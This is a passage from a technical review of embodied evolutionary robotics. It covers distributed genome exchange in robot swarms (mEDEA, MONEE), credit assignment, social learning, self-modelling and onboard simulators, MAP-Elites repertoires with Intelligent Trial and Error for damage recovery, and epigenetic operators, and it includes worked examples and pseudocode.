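Each robot chooses a genome from its list at random, so selection happens across the group rather than within each robot. Every genome is deleted from its own robot after 400 steps and survives only through the copies already sent to other robots. A genome that drives its robot into a corner reaches no other robot and vanishes. One that uses up its robot's energy halfway through its lifetime stops being broadcast at that point. After many generations, the remaining genomes are those whose robots keep running and keep meeting others. A robot that has received no genomes by the end of a lifetime stands still, with no genome, until another robot passes.

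This pressure exists only if some robots don't meet each other. If every robot met all the others in each lifetime, every list would contain the whole group's genomes, each equally likely to be selected. The genomes would then change at random, and better ones would have no advantage.

Bredeche and Montanier tested mEDEA in simulation, with 100 robots modelled on the e-puck in an arena with a few obstacles. For the first 75 generations, the robots' energy did not run down. Then, without warning, each robot began to use one unit per step from a store of at most 400, which it could refill by driving over food items worth 100 units each. This lasted another 75 generations. The arena had 2,000 food items, which grew back more slowly when more robots were active.

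The team repeated the test in a longer paper, *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents* (Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, 2011), which gives the exact rule for how long an item took to return. With n robots active, for n between 50 and 100, it took 72n − 3,200 steps. For 80 robots that is 2,560 steps, so the arena could supply at most 2,000 × 100 / 2,560 ≈ 78 units per step. The robots would use 80 units per step, so even perfect coordination could not have kept them all going.

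When the rules changed, the number of active robots dropped and then recovered as the few surviving genomes that suited the new conditions spread. The whole group died out in 3 of 100 runs. Before the change, robots avoided obstacles and stayed fairly local, but later genomes produced long journeys with some circling, which kept robots out of areas that no longer had food. Some robots also drove towards food they detected.

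Because there was no score to show whether later genomes were better, the researchers took ten genomes from ten different generations, gave each one to ten robots, switched off mutation and let the copying continue for 100 generations. Genomes from later generations tended to take over more of the robots. This is good evidence that mEDEA improves survival under its own rules, but under those rules the program refilled robots that had run out of energy, so that they could take up a new genome in the next generation. On a real site, a person or a recovery vehicle would have to refill them.

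### A meeting place with no other use

Another experiment in the 2011 paper shows how strongly mEDEA selects for meeting other robots. Simulated robots in an empty arena could sense the direction and distance of a "sun" that gave them no energy or other benefit. Every 50 generations the sun vanished and another appeared at the opposite end of the arena. The researchers ran 5,112 simulations, with 10 to 80 robots and three radio ranges, and examined by hand one run for each of the 213 combinations of robot count and radio range.

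In 59% of those runs, the robots came to gather at the sun. In 8% they gathered on the side away from it, and in 20% the group died out, mostly where robots were few and radio range was short. Of the runs with 50 robots or more, 85% ended with all the robots heading for the sun. The sun was the easiest place for robots to find one another, so genomes that made robots drive towards it left more copies. The same process might lead a company's swarm inspecting a warehouse to crowd around a bright window.

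Bredeche and colleagues then ran mEDEA on up to 20 physical e-pucks in an arena of 280 by 230 cm. Each robot ran the algorithm on its own small Linux computer, but a camera system outside the arena tracked the robots, supplied the sun's position, and determined which robots were close enough to exchange genomes over WiFi. To suit a small group, the researchers removed the hidden neurons to shorten the search, limited each list to 17 genomes so that robots could not collect everyone's, and gave a new random genome to any robot that had been inactive for five generations.

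In one run with 19 robots, a habit of driving to the sun began to spread in the first few minutes, but after 400 seconds it collapsed and the number of active robots fell to 8. By 800 seconds the habit was returning, and for a time all 19 robots were active, most of them near the sun. At 1,400 seconds an experimenter moved the sun to the other end of the arena. The number of active robots dropped to 14, then climbed to 18 as the robots followed it.

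Seven other runs with similar settings gave comparable results, and shared habits again appeared and disappeared. The e-pucks' proximity sensors could barely detect an obstacle more than a centimetre away, and robots that collided temporarily lost contact with the exchange, so it is impressive that evolution worked at all. But each run lasted only 30 to 45 minutes, and the robots had no job to do.

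### Adding a task

MONEE (Multi-Objective aNd open-Ended Evolution) gives such a group tasks to perform. In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014), the environment still determines which genomes reach other robots, but task performance affects which of those genomes the robots adopt.

Each robot alternates between working and listening. A working robot drives around collecting items, and when it passes a listening robot, it sends its genome and its item count. When its working period ends, the robot stops and listens. It then chooses a parent from the genomes it has received, favouring those with high counts, makes a mutated copy and goes back to work.

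If there are two kinds of item, the robot also needs a way to compare them. MONEE uses a kind of market, in which items are worth more when they are scarcer in the counts the robot receives. For instance, if a listening robot's visitors have collected 80 red items and 20 green ones, each green item could count as much as four red ones. A genome then has a better chance of becoming a parent if its robot collected the scarcer kind.

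Haasdijk and colleagues tested MONEE on 100 simulated robots and found that the robots took up the task without losing their ability to survive and spread. But rewarding the task does not guarantee that the genome of the robot that does it best will spread. Suppose genome A leads its robot to collect 10 items and meet 2 other robots in a lifetime, while genome B leads its robot to collect 4 and meet 8. For simplicity, suppose also that all ten copies they leave behind go into one pool.

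| | Genome A | Genome B |
|---|---|---|
| Items collected | 10 | 4 |
| Copies left in other robots | 2 | 8 |
| Weight under random choice | 2 | 8 |
| Weight if each copy counts by items collected | 2 × 10 = 20 | 8 × 4 = 32 |

Random choice, as in mEDEA, favours B by four to one. Weighting the choice by items collected narrows the gap, but B still leads by 32 to 20 despite collecting fewer than half as many items as A. A would have to meet at least four robots to overtake B.

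A designer could reward the task more steeply by weighting each copy by the square of the items collected, which would put A ahead by 200 to 128. Alternatively, each robot could always adopt the genome with the highest count on its list. A would then take over both robots it met, but B would still take over at least six of the eight it met, because six never received A. A would need several more generations to catch up.

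Making genomes easier to pass on also helps, because it reduces the advantage of meeting other robots often. If a longer radio range raised the meetings to 6 for A and 10 for B, the weighted totals would be 60 and 40, in A's favour. This fits Bredeche and colleagues' report, from the MONEE work, that designers can to some extent adjust the balance between environment and task by changing how easily robots transmit genomes.

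At the far end of that range, every robot can reach every other, as in Karafotias and colleagues' simulation of ten e-pucks. To mate, a robot compares candidates from the whole group and picks a partner by fitness. It then goes ahead with a probability equal to the partner's fitness divided by the product of its own fitness and a constant s. If a robot has fitness 0.8 and its partner 0.6, that probability is 0.75 with s = 1 and 0.375 with s = 2. The child replaces the robot that started the exchange.

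Karafotias and colleagues compared this algorithm with the encapsulated (μ+1)-ONLINE on seeking light, avoiding obstacles and patrolling as a group. Neither was clearly better at the tasks, but the distributed algorithm performed more consistently and depended less on its settings, which matters when nobody can retune a deployed group. However, it needs contact between all the robots, which becomes hard to maintain as the group grows or spreads out. The researchers suggest a network in which each robot keeps a short list of contacts and updates it by passing messages along, but did not use one in these experiments.

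### When survival and work conflict

In the example, B spread instead of A because meeting others and collecting items were different activities. The conflict between spreading a genome and doing the task is worse when the task is dangerous or uses up something robots need to survive. A robot that enters a collapsed tunnel to search for people may do exactly what its owner wants and never meet another robot again. Its genome is then lost, while the genomes of robots that waited outside keep spreading.

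Steyven and colleagues showed in 2016 that the environment alone can shift this balance. When they varied how much energy was available and how much each portion was worth, the evolving group developed a range of behaviours. A swarm that evolves useful behaviours on a site with plenty of charging points may therefore evolve different ones where charging points are scarce, with no change to its software.

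Increasing the reward for the task may not help. Haasdijk and Eigenhuis state their finding in the title of their 2016 study, *Increasing reward in biased natural selection decreases task performance*. A reward could backfire if, for example, robots receive energy for each item they collect. A robot could then collect a few items early on and live off that energy while it drives around meeting others.

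Another approach is to add a fitness measure to mEDEA that influences selection without fully determining it. *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, a thesis, tests two versions of this, both of which measure a robot's fitness relative to other robots. In one, the measure affects how a genome spreads, and in the other it affects which genome a robot chooses. Both helped a simulated swarm maintain its energy for longer. This makes the group better at surviving, which any task requires, but the designer still has to find a way to reward the task itself.

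### Why specialists are rare

Many jobs go better if robots divide the work, for example with some scouting and others carrying. According to Bredeche and colleagues, embodied evolution produces cooperation fairly easily among robots with similar genomes, but it produces groups with two or more distinct types only under very specific conditions.

Exchanging genomes is part of the problem. Suppose 90 robots have evolved to collect red items and 10 to collect blue ones, and each robot chooses its next genome at random from five it has received. If the robots mix freely, the chance that none of the five comes from a blue specialist is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Chance alone could wipe out the blue type within a few generations. Choosing by score makes this more likely if red items are easier to find, because red specialists then collect more items everywhere. If robots also recombine genomes, the child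 of a red and a blue specialist may be good at neither job.

MONEE's market solved only part of this problem when Bangel and Haasdijk examined it in 2017. The market raises the value of blue items as they become rare, which kept the group from concentrating on a single task, but individual robots did not become specialists. This isn't very surprising, since a robot that collects some of each kind does well at any exchange rate.

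Separating the types would protect them better. Watson and colleagues suggested that robots might evolve a preference for one part of the working area, and so exchange genomes mainly with others of their own type. They acknowledged that mating behaviour could become elaborate and take time away from the task.

A different solution is to put the variety inside each robot. *On an Immuno-inspired Distributed, Embodied Action-Evolution cum Selection Algorithm* (2018) describes a method that evolves several subcontrollers across a group and selects among them. Each subcontroller handles a different part of the problem, as different antibodies handle different invaders in an immune system. The paper reports trials on a collective of real robots. A robot using this kind of scheme can switch jobs when conditions change, so the group doesn't depend on preserving rare types.

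### Who earned the result

So far each robot has scored its own fitness, as in all the task-based research that Bredeche and colleagues reviewed in 2018. But owners usually care about what the whole group achieves. If every robot goes to the largest patch of food, each may collect a respectable amount, but the smaller patches go untouched and the group collects less than it could.

The gap is widest when one robot's work raises only another robot's score. In simulations by Hansen and colleagues, Thymio II robots had to form a chain to relay messages between two distant sites. A robot correctly placed partway along an unfinished chain has done its part, but there is no connection yet to reward. Scoring every robot by whether the sites are connected doesn't solve this, because a robot wandering uselessly when the chain is completed would receive the same credit as the rest.

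Working out each robot's share of the group's result is called the credit assignment problem. Cooperative game theory has an exact answer, the Shapley value, which is the average amount a member adds to the group's result over all the orders in which the members could have joined. For example, a carrier robot might bring home 6 items on its own, while a clearer robot, which moves rubble, brings home none. Together they might bring home 10, because the clearer shortens the carrier's route.

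| Order of joining | Carrier adds | Clearer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier, then clearer | 6 | 4 |
| Clearer, then carrier | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 2 |

If each robot counted only the items it brought home, the carrier would score 10 and the clearer 0, and evolution would soon remove the genome for clearing rubble. The Shapley values add up to the true total of 10 and give the clearer some credit.

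These methods require too many tests to run during deployment. Ten robots can form 1,023 different teams of one or more, and testing each team for ten minutes would take about a week. Twenty robots can form over a million teams. Every test would also have to start from the same conditions, which is possible in a simulator but not on a site where the rubble has already moved. Bredeche and colleagues therefore recommend using them to compare candidate controllers before deployment. They know of no general way to estimate a robot's contribution while the group is at work.

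A person watching the group might notice things the robots cannot measure. Kemeling and Haasdijk studied user feedback in embodied evolution in 2017. Bredeche and colleagues suggest that such feedback could train a surrogate model, a program that learns to predict what the user wants. The user would judge a sample of behaviours, and the robots could use the model's predictions as scores the rest of the time. The user would then not have to watch constantly, which is often impossible where adaptation would be most useful. But the user may also be unable to tell which robot deserves credit, and the model's predictions would be least reliable if the robots evolved behaviour quite unlike anything in the sample, as they may.

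### Copying what others have learned

What a robot learns is normally lost along with its controller. In social learning, robots share what they have learned as well as their genomes, and the robots that receive it can use it immediately. A good controller can then spread without one genome having to replace another.

Jacqueline Heinerman and colleagues combined evolution with individual and social learning on six physical robots that had to avoid obstacles. Evolution set which sensors a robot used, and each robot learned its own controller for that set. In some runs the robots could also send their learned controllers to one another. Robots that shared controllers learned faster and ended up with better ones than robots that learned alone. Obstacle avoidance suits sharing because a controller that keeps one robot away from walls should do the same for another with similar sensors. Sharing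 would probably help less in a group that needs its members to do different jobs.

Bredeche and colleagues suggest borrowing a more selective form of copying from great tits. Young birds learn mostly from their own rewards, while adults tend to copy what most other birds do, even when another behaviour would bring greater rewards. Together, these habits let a population settle on useful behaviour and still adapt when its surroundings change. In robots, the proportion of copying would need to be chosen carefully, since a group that copied too readily could settle on a pointless habit, such as gathering at the sun.

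Learning can also hinder evolution. *An investigation of environmental influence on the benefits of adaptation mechanisms* discusses earlier experiments in which learning hid the weaknesses of poorly adapted members of a group. Suppose one genome produces a controller that scores 0.6 at first, another produces one that scores 0.3, and both reach 0.7 after ten minutes of learning. If the robots compare scores only after those ten minutes, the two genomes score the same and selection does not favor the better one. Each robot that receives the worse genome then spends its first ten minutes making up the difference through learning.

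## Searching a model or a stored repertoire before acting

A robot can reduce the number of physical trials it needs by first testing candidate controllers in a model of its own body or in an onboard simulator, or by choosing from a collection of behaviours that its makers evolved before deployment. These methods replace physical trials with predictions, so their success depends on how well the predictions match the real robot and its surroundings.

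### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that could recover from damage by working out what had happened to its body. It had eight motorised joints, each with a sensor, and two tilt sensors. At first, its program had no description of how its parts connected, and the robot could only move and measure how its body tilted in response.

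The robot began with a random movement. The program then evolved 15 candidate models, each a simulated body with its own arrangement of parts, and favoured the models that tilted as the real robot had. Next, it searched for a movement that would make the models' predictions differ as much as possible, and the robot performed that movement. The new readings helped rule out some models, and the cycle continued for 16 movements. The program then evolved a walking gait in the most accurate model, and the real robot walked with it.

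Suppose one model of the robot has a leg attached to the body, and another has the same leg attached to the end of a neighbouring leg. A single tilt reading can distinguish them if the robot makes a movement for which one model predicts a tilt of 5° and the other predicts 20°. Lifting the leg wouldn't help if both models predict a tilt of 5° for that movement.

When it chose movements this way, the robot inferred the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 of 30 experiments, compared with 7 of 30 when it made 16 random movements and fitted the models afterwards, and 8 of 30 when it alternated random movements with modelling. All three versions used about 250,000 simulations. Even the best version got the robot's shape wrong more than half the time, and a robot in the field couldn't check its model against its true shape. Disagreement among the final models tended to be higher when they were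 less accurate (a rank correlation of 0.425), so it gave a rough warning of error. The researchers therefore took the best model from the experiment with the least disagreement and used it to evolve 30 gaits. These generally moved the real robot forward, unlike 30 random behaviours.

They then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving the leg 9.7 cm long. The program resumed its search from the earlier model, keeping the arrangement of the parts fixed and changing only their lengths. After another 16 movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length was wrong by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 cm and 4.6 cm for the two versions that used random movements. The program then evolved a new gait in the corrected model, and this gait got the robot moving forward again.

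These averages measure how well the robot found the damage. The evidence that it could walk again is mainly an example gait, with no comparison of speeds before and after. Still, the robot needed only 16 test movements, whereas earlier robots that recovered by physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands. The evolution took place after the damage, but inside the model.

### Evolving the simulator as well

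Bongard and colleagues ran their simulation on a computer outside the robot. *The Distributed Co-Evolution of an On-Board Simulator and Controller for Swarm Robot Behaviours* (O'Dowd, Studley and Winfield, 2014) describes ten e-puck robots that each ran their own simulator on a small attached Linux computer. The robots had to find food and carry it to a nest, and in some experiments a lamp stood over the nest or on the opposite side of the arena.

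Each robot evolved ten controllers in its simulator, testing each one for 60 simulated seconds. A controller consisted of two numbers, one setting what the robot did when carrying food and the other what it did when not carrying any. Each number could make the robot drive towards the light, drive away from it or search at random, so there were only nine possible combinations. A robot carrying food should drive towards the light when the lamp is over the nest and away from it when the lamp is on the far side.

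The best controller in the simulator then drove the real robot, and the robot's success at collecting food became the simulator's score. When two robots came within 25 cm, they exchanged simulator genomes and scores. A simulator with the lamp in the wrong place would select controllers that took food the wrong way, so it would score badly and tend to be replaced by simulators from more successful robots. Controllers therefore evolved inside each robot while simulators evolved across the group, both online and onboard.

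This arrangement avoids comparing the simulator directly with reality, which would require a robot to test many controllers in both. But it relies on a loose connection between the simulator's quality and the robot's performance. A robot may find food by luck with a bad simulator, or spend its trial stuck behind other robots with a good one. O'Dowd and colleagues report that the simulators adapted to the state of the real environment, but only to the extent that the robots' performance carried information about it. The food and the nest were virtual, and an external camera system tracked the robots and signalled to them when they had reached either one.

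### Fifteen minutes to a readable controller

By 2019 small robots could carry much faster computers. In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues used nine "Xpucks", e-pucks fitted with graphics processors that together could do more than a trillion calculations per second. The robots had to push a frisbee towards one wall of a 2 by 1.5 metre arena. Their score was the frisbee's average speed towards that wall as a fraction of a robot's top speed of 13 cm per second, and it was negative if the frisbee went the wrong way.

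The controllers were behaviour trees, which are branching sets of rules that people can read. The program works through the tree from the top ten times a second. The leaves read sensors or set a direction of travel, and each returns success, failure or "still running" to the branch above it. A sequence branch tries its parts in order and stops if one fails, so it can express "if the frisbee is straight ahead, push". A selection branch stops at the first part that succeeds, so it can express "avoid the obstacle, or otherwise look for the frisbee".

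Each robot kept a population of 256 trees and tested every tree for 60 simulated seconds, with all nine robots in the simulation. After each generation, each robot broadcast its best tree and replaced its eight worst with good ones from other robots. Every two minutes, the real robot switched to the best tree it had evolved so far. A run lasted 16 minutes, during which each robot completed 84 generations on average. The group ran about 84 × 256 × 9 ≈ 194,000 simulations per run, or more than four months of simulated time.

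Over 20 runs, the average score on the real robots rose from 0.004 in the first two minutes with evolved trees to 0.085 in the last two, when the frisbee moved about 1.1 cm per second. The final score, reached within a quarter of an hour, was above 0.1 in 11 runs, which the researchers treated as reasonable performance. In four runs, however, the frisbee was moving the wrong way on balance at the end.

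The average score in simulation was 0.205, more than twice the real-world average. Jones and colleagues had tried to narrow the reality gap by matching the simulator's friction to recorded pushes, adding ten times the motion noise they had measured, and giving every robot a built-in routine for avoiding collisions. They found a significant difference between simulation and reality in only two of the 20 runs, and attributed the differences in the rest to sampling error. Sampling error could explain the difference in any single run, because two minutes of pushing is a noisy measure. But the average difference over all 20 runs is more than four times its standard error, so a real gap remained.

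The controllers were readable, so the researchers could find out why a successful one worked. The tree that dominated the run with the highest simulated score had 134 nodes, which an automatic procedure cut to nine without changing the tree's behaviour. With this tree, a robot circles anticlockwise until it sees the frisbee, then turns towards it. Once the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot pushes it if facing the target wall, but not if facing the other way. A single robot tends to push the frisbee in a circle, but two robots side by side correct each other's drift. Knowing this, the researchers adjusted four numbers by hand, which raised the group's simulated score from 0.27 to 0.30 and a single robot's from 0.039 to 0.12.

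In ProcessOnline's *Research team builds robots that can learn to swarm on the go* (2019), Simon Jones argues for readable controllers on safety grounds, because people can analyse them before trusting them. In this experiment, however, the robots switched to new behaviour trees every two minutes, and the researchers analysed the trees afterwards.

ProcessOnline also describes the swarm as having "no reliance on external infrastructure". That is true of the evolution, which ran online and onboard, but a motion-tracking system in the arena supplied each robot's compass reading and its neighbours' positions. The experimenters also moved the frisbee back to the middle whenever it reached an end wall. Jones and colleagues say that extra hardware on the robots could provide the compass readings and neighbour positions instead.

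### Evolving thousands of gaits in advance

A behaviour repertoire is a stored collection of varied, pre-tested behaviours that a robot can choose from after deployment. Ordinary evolution is poorly suited to building one because its population tends to converge on variations of a single good solution. If the robot is damaged, most of those variations are likely to fail together.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, introduced an algorithm called MAP-Elites to keep the solutions varied. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The researchers divided possible gaits into types according to how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Each leg's share could be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types. MAP-Elites treats these as the cells of a grid and looks for the fastest gait in each cell:

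```
grid = empty

repeat 40 million times:

    if fewer than 400 gaits have been tried:
        gait = random settings
    else:
        gait = mutated copy of a random gait from the grid

    simulate gait for 5 seconds
    cell  = share of time each leg touched the ground
    speed = distance covered / 5

    if cell is empty or gait is faster than the one in it:
        put gait and its speed in cell
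```

A new gait competes only with the gait already in its cell. Suppose a fast gait mutates so that it barely uses the middle left leg, which slows the robot. Ordinary evolution would probably discard the new gait, but MAP-Elites keeps it if it is the fastest of its type so far. It may have little use on an undamaged robot, but it could be one of the best gaits available if that leg breaks off. Storing it also helps the search, because a mutated copy of one type of gait can be a good example of another.

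The researchers built eight of these maps, each containing about 13,000 gaits. Each map took about two weeks to compute on a 16-core computer. A manufacturer would have to do this only once for each robot design, before deployment.

Lucky scores are a problem here too, because a gait that scores higher than it should in a noisy simulation can keep better gaits out of its cell. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020) studied this in simulated drones and found that a moderate number of repeat tests made the repertoire more reliable without adding too much computation.

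### Choosing a gait after damage

Trying 13,000 gaits one by one on a damaged robot would take more than a day at 8 seconds each. Cully and colleagues combined the map with a search method in which each test gives information about many gaits, and called the procedure Intelligent Trial and Error. It starts when the robot's performance drops below a threshold set by the user, and the robot doesn't need to diagnose the damage.

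The speeds in the map serve as first predictions. When the robot tests a gait and it turns out slower than predicted, similar gaits will probably be slower as well. The method represents this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty, and assumes that similar gaits have similar errors. After one test, ignoring measurement noise, the prediction for any other gait becomes

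new prediction = old prediction + correlation × (measured speed − predicted speed)

The correlation falls as the two gaits differ more in how they use the legs. With the settings for the six-legged robot, it is about 0.75 if the share of time one leg spends on the ground differs by 25 percentage points, and about 0.06 if one gait keeps a leg on the ground all the time and the other never uses it.

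Suppose the map contains three gaits, A, B and C. B is similar to A, with a correlation of 0.8, while C is very different from A, with a correlation of 0.05. The robot tests A first because A has the highest prediction, 0.40, but it measures only 0.10, an error of 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30.

| Gait | Prediction from the map | Correlation with A | Prediction after testing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 (measured) |
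| B | 0.38 | 0.8 | 0.38 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.14 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.285 |

C now has the highest predicted score, although it began with the lowest. A search that worked down the original list would have tried B next.

After several tests, the full update is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

where μ(x) is the new prediction for gait x and P(x) is the map's prediction. The vector k contains the correlations between x and each tested gait, and the matrix K contains the correlations among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. The vectors m and p contain the measured and originally predicted speeds of those gaits. Multiplying by the inverse of K prevents two tests of nearly identical gaits from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. The uncertainty σ(x) also shrinks near gaits that the robot has tested, according to

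σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k

The program calculates μ(x) + κσ(x) for every gait and tests the one with the highest value next. The constant κ sets how much the search favours gaits whose speed is uncertain. For the six-legged robot it was only 0.05, because the map already gave a good indication of which gaits to try. In the example, B's uncertainty is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so its total is 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.17. C's uncertainty is almost 1, so its total is about 0.335, and the robot tests C.

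The search stops when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. After testing A, the best measured speed is 0.10 and the highest prediction is 0.285, so the robot continues. If C then measures 0.27 and B's prediction stays well below that, the robot stops and uses C.

### How quickly the robots recovered

Cully and colleagues tested the physical six-legged robot in six conditions, with 40 experiments in each. They compared the speed of the gaits the search found with a standard hand-designed gait, which moves the legs in two groups of three. The table gives the median speeds of the gaits the search found.

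| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot needed a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Ninety per cent of the experiments took 3 to 16 trials and 24 to 134 seconds, so a few took longer than the "less than two minutes" given in the paper's summary. The healthy robot found a fast gait in a median of 3 trials. The search reached its limit of 20 trials without meeting the stopping rule in only 2 of the 240 experiments.

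The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it wasn't designed for five legs. A comparison in simulation gives better evidence that the map matters. The same kind of statistical search didn't find working gaits when it was run directly on the 36 numbers, without a map. The map reduces the search from 36 dimensions to six, and every gait in it works at least on an undamaged simulated robot.

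The method also worked on an arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers damaged the arm in 14 ways, such as by jamming a joint or adding a permanent 45° error, and ran 15 experiments for each. In 12 of the 14, the arm always got within 5 cm of the bin's centre, taking a median of fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of the experiments.

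In Intelligent Trial and Error, all the gaits and arm positions evolve before deployment and the robot only selects from them during recovery, so the method is not online evolution in the sense used for the Thymio robots. Selecting takes the robot much less computation than evolving would. Cully and colleagues ran all the calculations on a 16-core computer, but they estimate that choosing the next gait takes about 15,000 arithmetic operations, which a smartphone could do in a second or two. Measuring the robot's speed with a depth camera needed far more computing power.

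### Continuing the job while adapting

In the experiments with the six-legged robot, each trial was a five-second walk done only to measure a gait's speed. A robot in a building would soon reach a wall and might have to return to open floor between trials. In 2018 Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis, Vassilis Vassiliades and Jean-Baptiste Mouret described a "reset-free" version that learns while the robot continues towards its destination. Its repertoire consists of short moves, and the map predicts where each one will take the robot. After every move, a Gaussian process corrects the predictions. If a damaged robot keeps ending up to the left of where it should be, the program allows for this when it plans the next few moves around the obstacles. They tested it on simulated robots and on a damaged physical six-legged robot.

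A large repertoire takes a long time to build and search, especially when the skills are complex. Maxime Allard and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with a hierarchical repertoire, which builds complex behaviours from simpler ones. A robot with 100 stored moves can make 1,000,000 (100³) three-move sequences without storing each one. If damage changes the result of one move, the robot can replace that move and keep the rest of the sequence. In maze tests, both in simulation and on a physical six-legged robot, the method needed fewer actions than the alternatives in the hardest conditions.

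Both methods still begin with a repertoire from a simulator. In 2025 Luca Grillotti and colleagues instead had a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, learn a varied set of gaits. This avoids the reality gap but brings back the need for physical trials. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller according to the rewards it receives, rather than evolving a population. When they damaged the robot, their method outperformed all the alternatives in three of five conditions on the real robot and five of nine in simulation.

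A person can also choose a behaviour from the repertoire. Engebraaten and colleagues evolved a repertoire for simulated drones that had to explore an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter at the same time. These tasks conflict, since the drones must keep moving to explore but maintain a better network if they stay in place. The repertoire contains behaviours that balance the tasks differently, so an operator could choose one that favours the network during an emergency and another that favours exploration later.

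Engebraaten and colleagues considered it infeasible to evolve such behaviours online because computing power was limited and results were needed quickly. Jones and colleagues' robots had evolved behaviours online for a simpler task a year earlier, so feasibility depends heavily on the task and the hardware. A repertoire remains attractive when the robot has a small computer or must respond within seconds.

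### When the answer is missing

In the two difficult conditions for the robotic arm, the repertoire didn't contain a solution. Its map had over 11,000 arm positions, grouped only by where the gripper ended up. After those two kinds of damage, the positions that would have reached the bin were not in the map because they were too different from the ones that worked before. Cully and colleagues acknowledge that searching the map can't solve the problem in such cases. They suggest that grouping the positions by more than the gripper's location would help, but the designer has to choose those groups before knowing what will break.

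The search may also end without finding a usable gait, and the stopping rule does not detect this. The rule compares the best measured speed with the highest remaining prediction, and the predictions fall as tests go badly. If no gait in the map can now exceed 0.05 m/s, the robot can stop searching and accept that speed because nothing better seems likely. A designer could add a minimum acceptable speed and have the robot stay where it is and call for help if no gait reaches it.

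Unfamiliar terrain causes a similar problem, though a modest change may not matter. Cully and colleagues built their maps for flat ground, but on simulated slopes the search still found gaits faster than the hand-designed one, whether or not the robot was damaged. A slope changes the speed of each gait but leaves many usable. On stairs or loose rubble, the map may contain no usable gait.

Models can also fail less obviously, because a program will fit its model to the sensor measurements even when the model can't represent their cause. After Bongard and colleagues' robot was damaged, the program could change only the lengths of the parts in its model. If a heavy load had tilted the robot instead, the program would still have found the lengths that best explained the tilt, then evolved a gait for a body the robot didn't have.

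Jones and colleagues' simulator didn't change during a run, and the real robots' scores had no effect on which trees survived. If three robots had broken down, the others would have kept evolving trees for a group of nine. O'Dowd and colleagues' robots could correct their simulators, but only in the features that the simulator genomes described. A genome that included a lamp's position but no obstacle could never evolve to include one.

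When predictions keep failing, a robot can instead evolve new controllers through physical trials, perhaps starting from the best behaviour it has found. The map or model no longer limits the search, but the robot loses the speed that made them useful. The navigation tests with Thymio robots suggest that a badly matched starting controller can be worse than a random one, so the robot may do better to discard the stored behaviour.

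## Epigenetic operators that change how a genome is expressed

A robot can also adapt by changing how its program reads a fixed genome. Researchers have built several epigenetic operators that do this, mostly in simulation. The operators differ in what triggers the change, whether it can happen while the robot is running, and whether later robots inherit it.

### A layer of marks over the genome

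Álvarez Camacho (2020), in *Modeling Epigenetic Evolutionary Algorithms*, divides the design into five parts: the marks, a layer that holds them, a function that adds, removes or alters them, a decoder that reads the genome through them, and a way for offspring to inherit them. For the Khepera's eighteen weights, a simple version could look like this:

```
genome = 18 weights                  # only mutation and recombination alter these
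marks  = 18 multipliers, all set to 1

while the robot is working:

    if an event calls for a change:              # marking
        alter one or more marks

    for each weight i:                           # decoding
        working_weight[i] = genome[i] × marks[i]

    drive the robot with working_weight

when another robot receives the genome:          # inheritance
    send the marks too, or reset them all to 1
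```

Suppose the weight from a front sensor to one wheel is −0.8. In a crowded room, the program raises that weight's mark from 1 to 1.5, so the working weight becomes −1.2 and the robot turns away from obstacles more sharply. When the robot leaves the room, the mark returns to 1 and the working weight returns to −0.8. A mark of 0 would cut off a failed sensor. A mutation could have the same effects, but it would overwrite the old value.

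In Álvarez Camacho's own scheme, the genome is a string of bits, and each mark has eight bits. Three select one of eight reading operations, such as reversing a stretch of the genome or copying the marked bit over its neighbours. The other five set the length of the stretch, from 1 to 32 bits. If the genome is 01001001 and a mark on the second bit copies it over a stretch of three, the decoder reads 01111001, but the stored genome doesn't change. During a marking period, each position has a 0.7% chance of gaining a mark, a 0.7% chance of losing one and a 0.6% chance of having one altered. The marks change at random, so they come to suit the environment only if selection favours the individuals that carry them. Álvarez Camacho tested the scheme on mathematical problems, not robots.

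Adding a layer of marks also increases the number of parameters the search must set, from 18 to 36 in the Khepera. Any improvement might therefore come from the extra parameters, or from extra trials spent setting them. A fair control would have the same number of parameters and trials and lack only the epigenetic rule.

### Wires that destroy one another

In *Epigenetic Operators and the Evolution of Physically Embodied Robots*, Brawer, Hill and colleagues (2017) tested an epigenetic operator on physical robots, which they believe nobody had done before. They used the Ana BBot, a small analogue robot with two light sensors, two infrared proximity sensors and two motors. Its behaviour depends on the wires that connect 122 pins on its circuit board. The pins form groups, and all the pins in a group do the same job.

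The genome was a string of 540 bits that specified where the wires went. A program converted the bits, four at a time, into digits from 0 to 9 and skipped larger values. Two digits set a wire's starting pin, and the next two set the direction and distance to its other end. A gene could specify several wires in a row, which the researchers called a thread. A thread might run from a light sensor through one of the board's artificial neurons to a motor.

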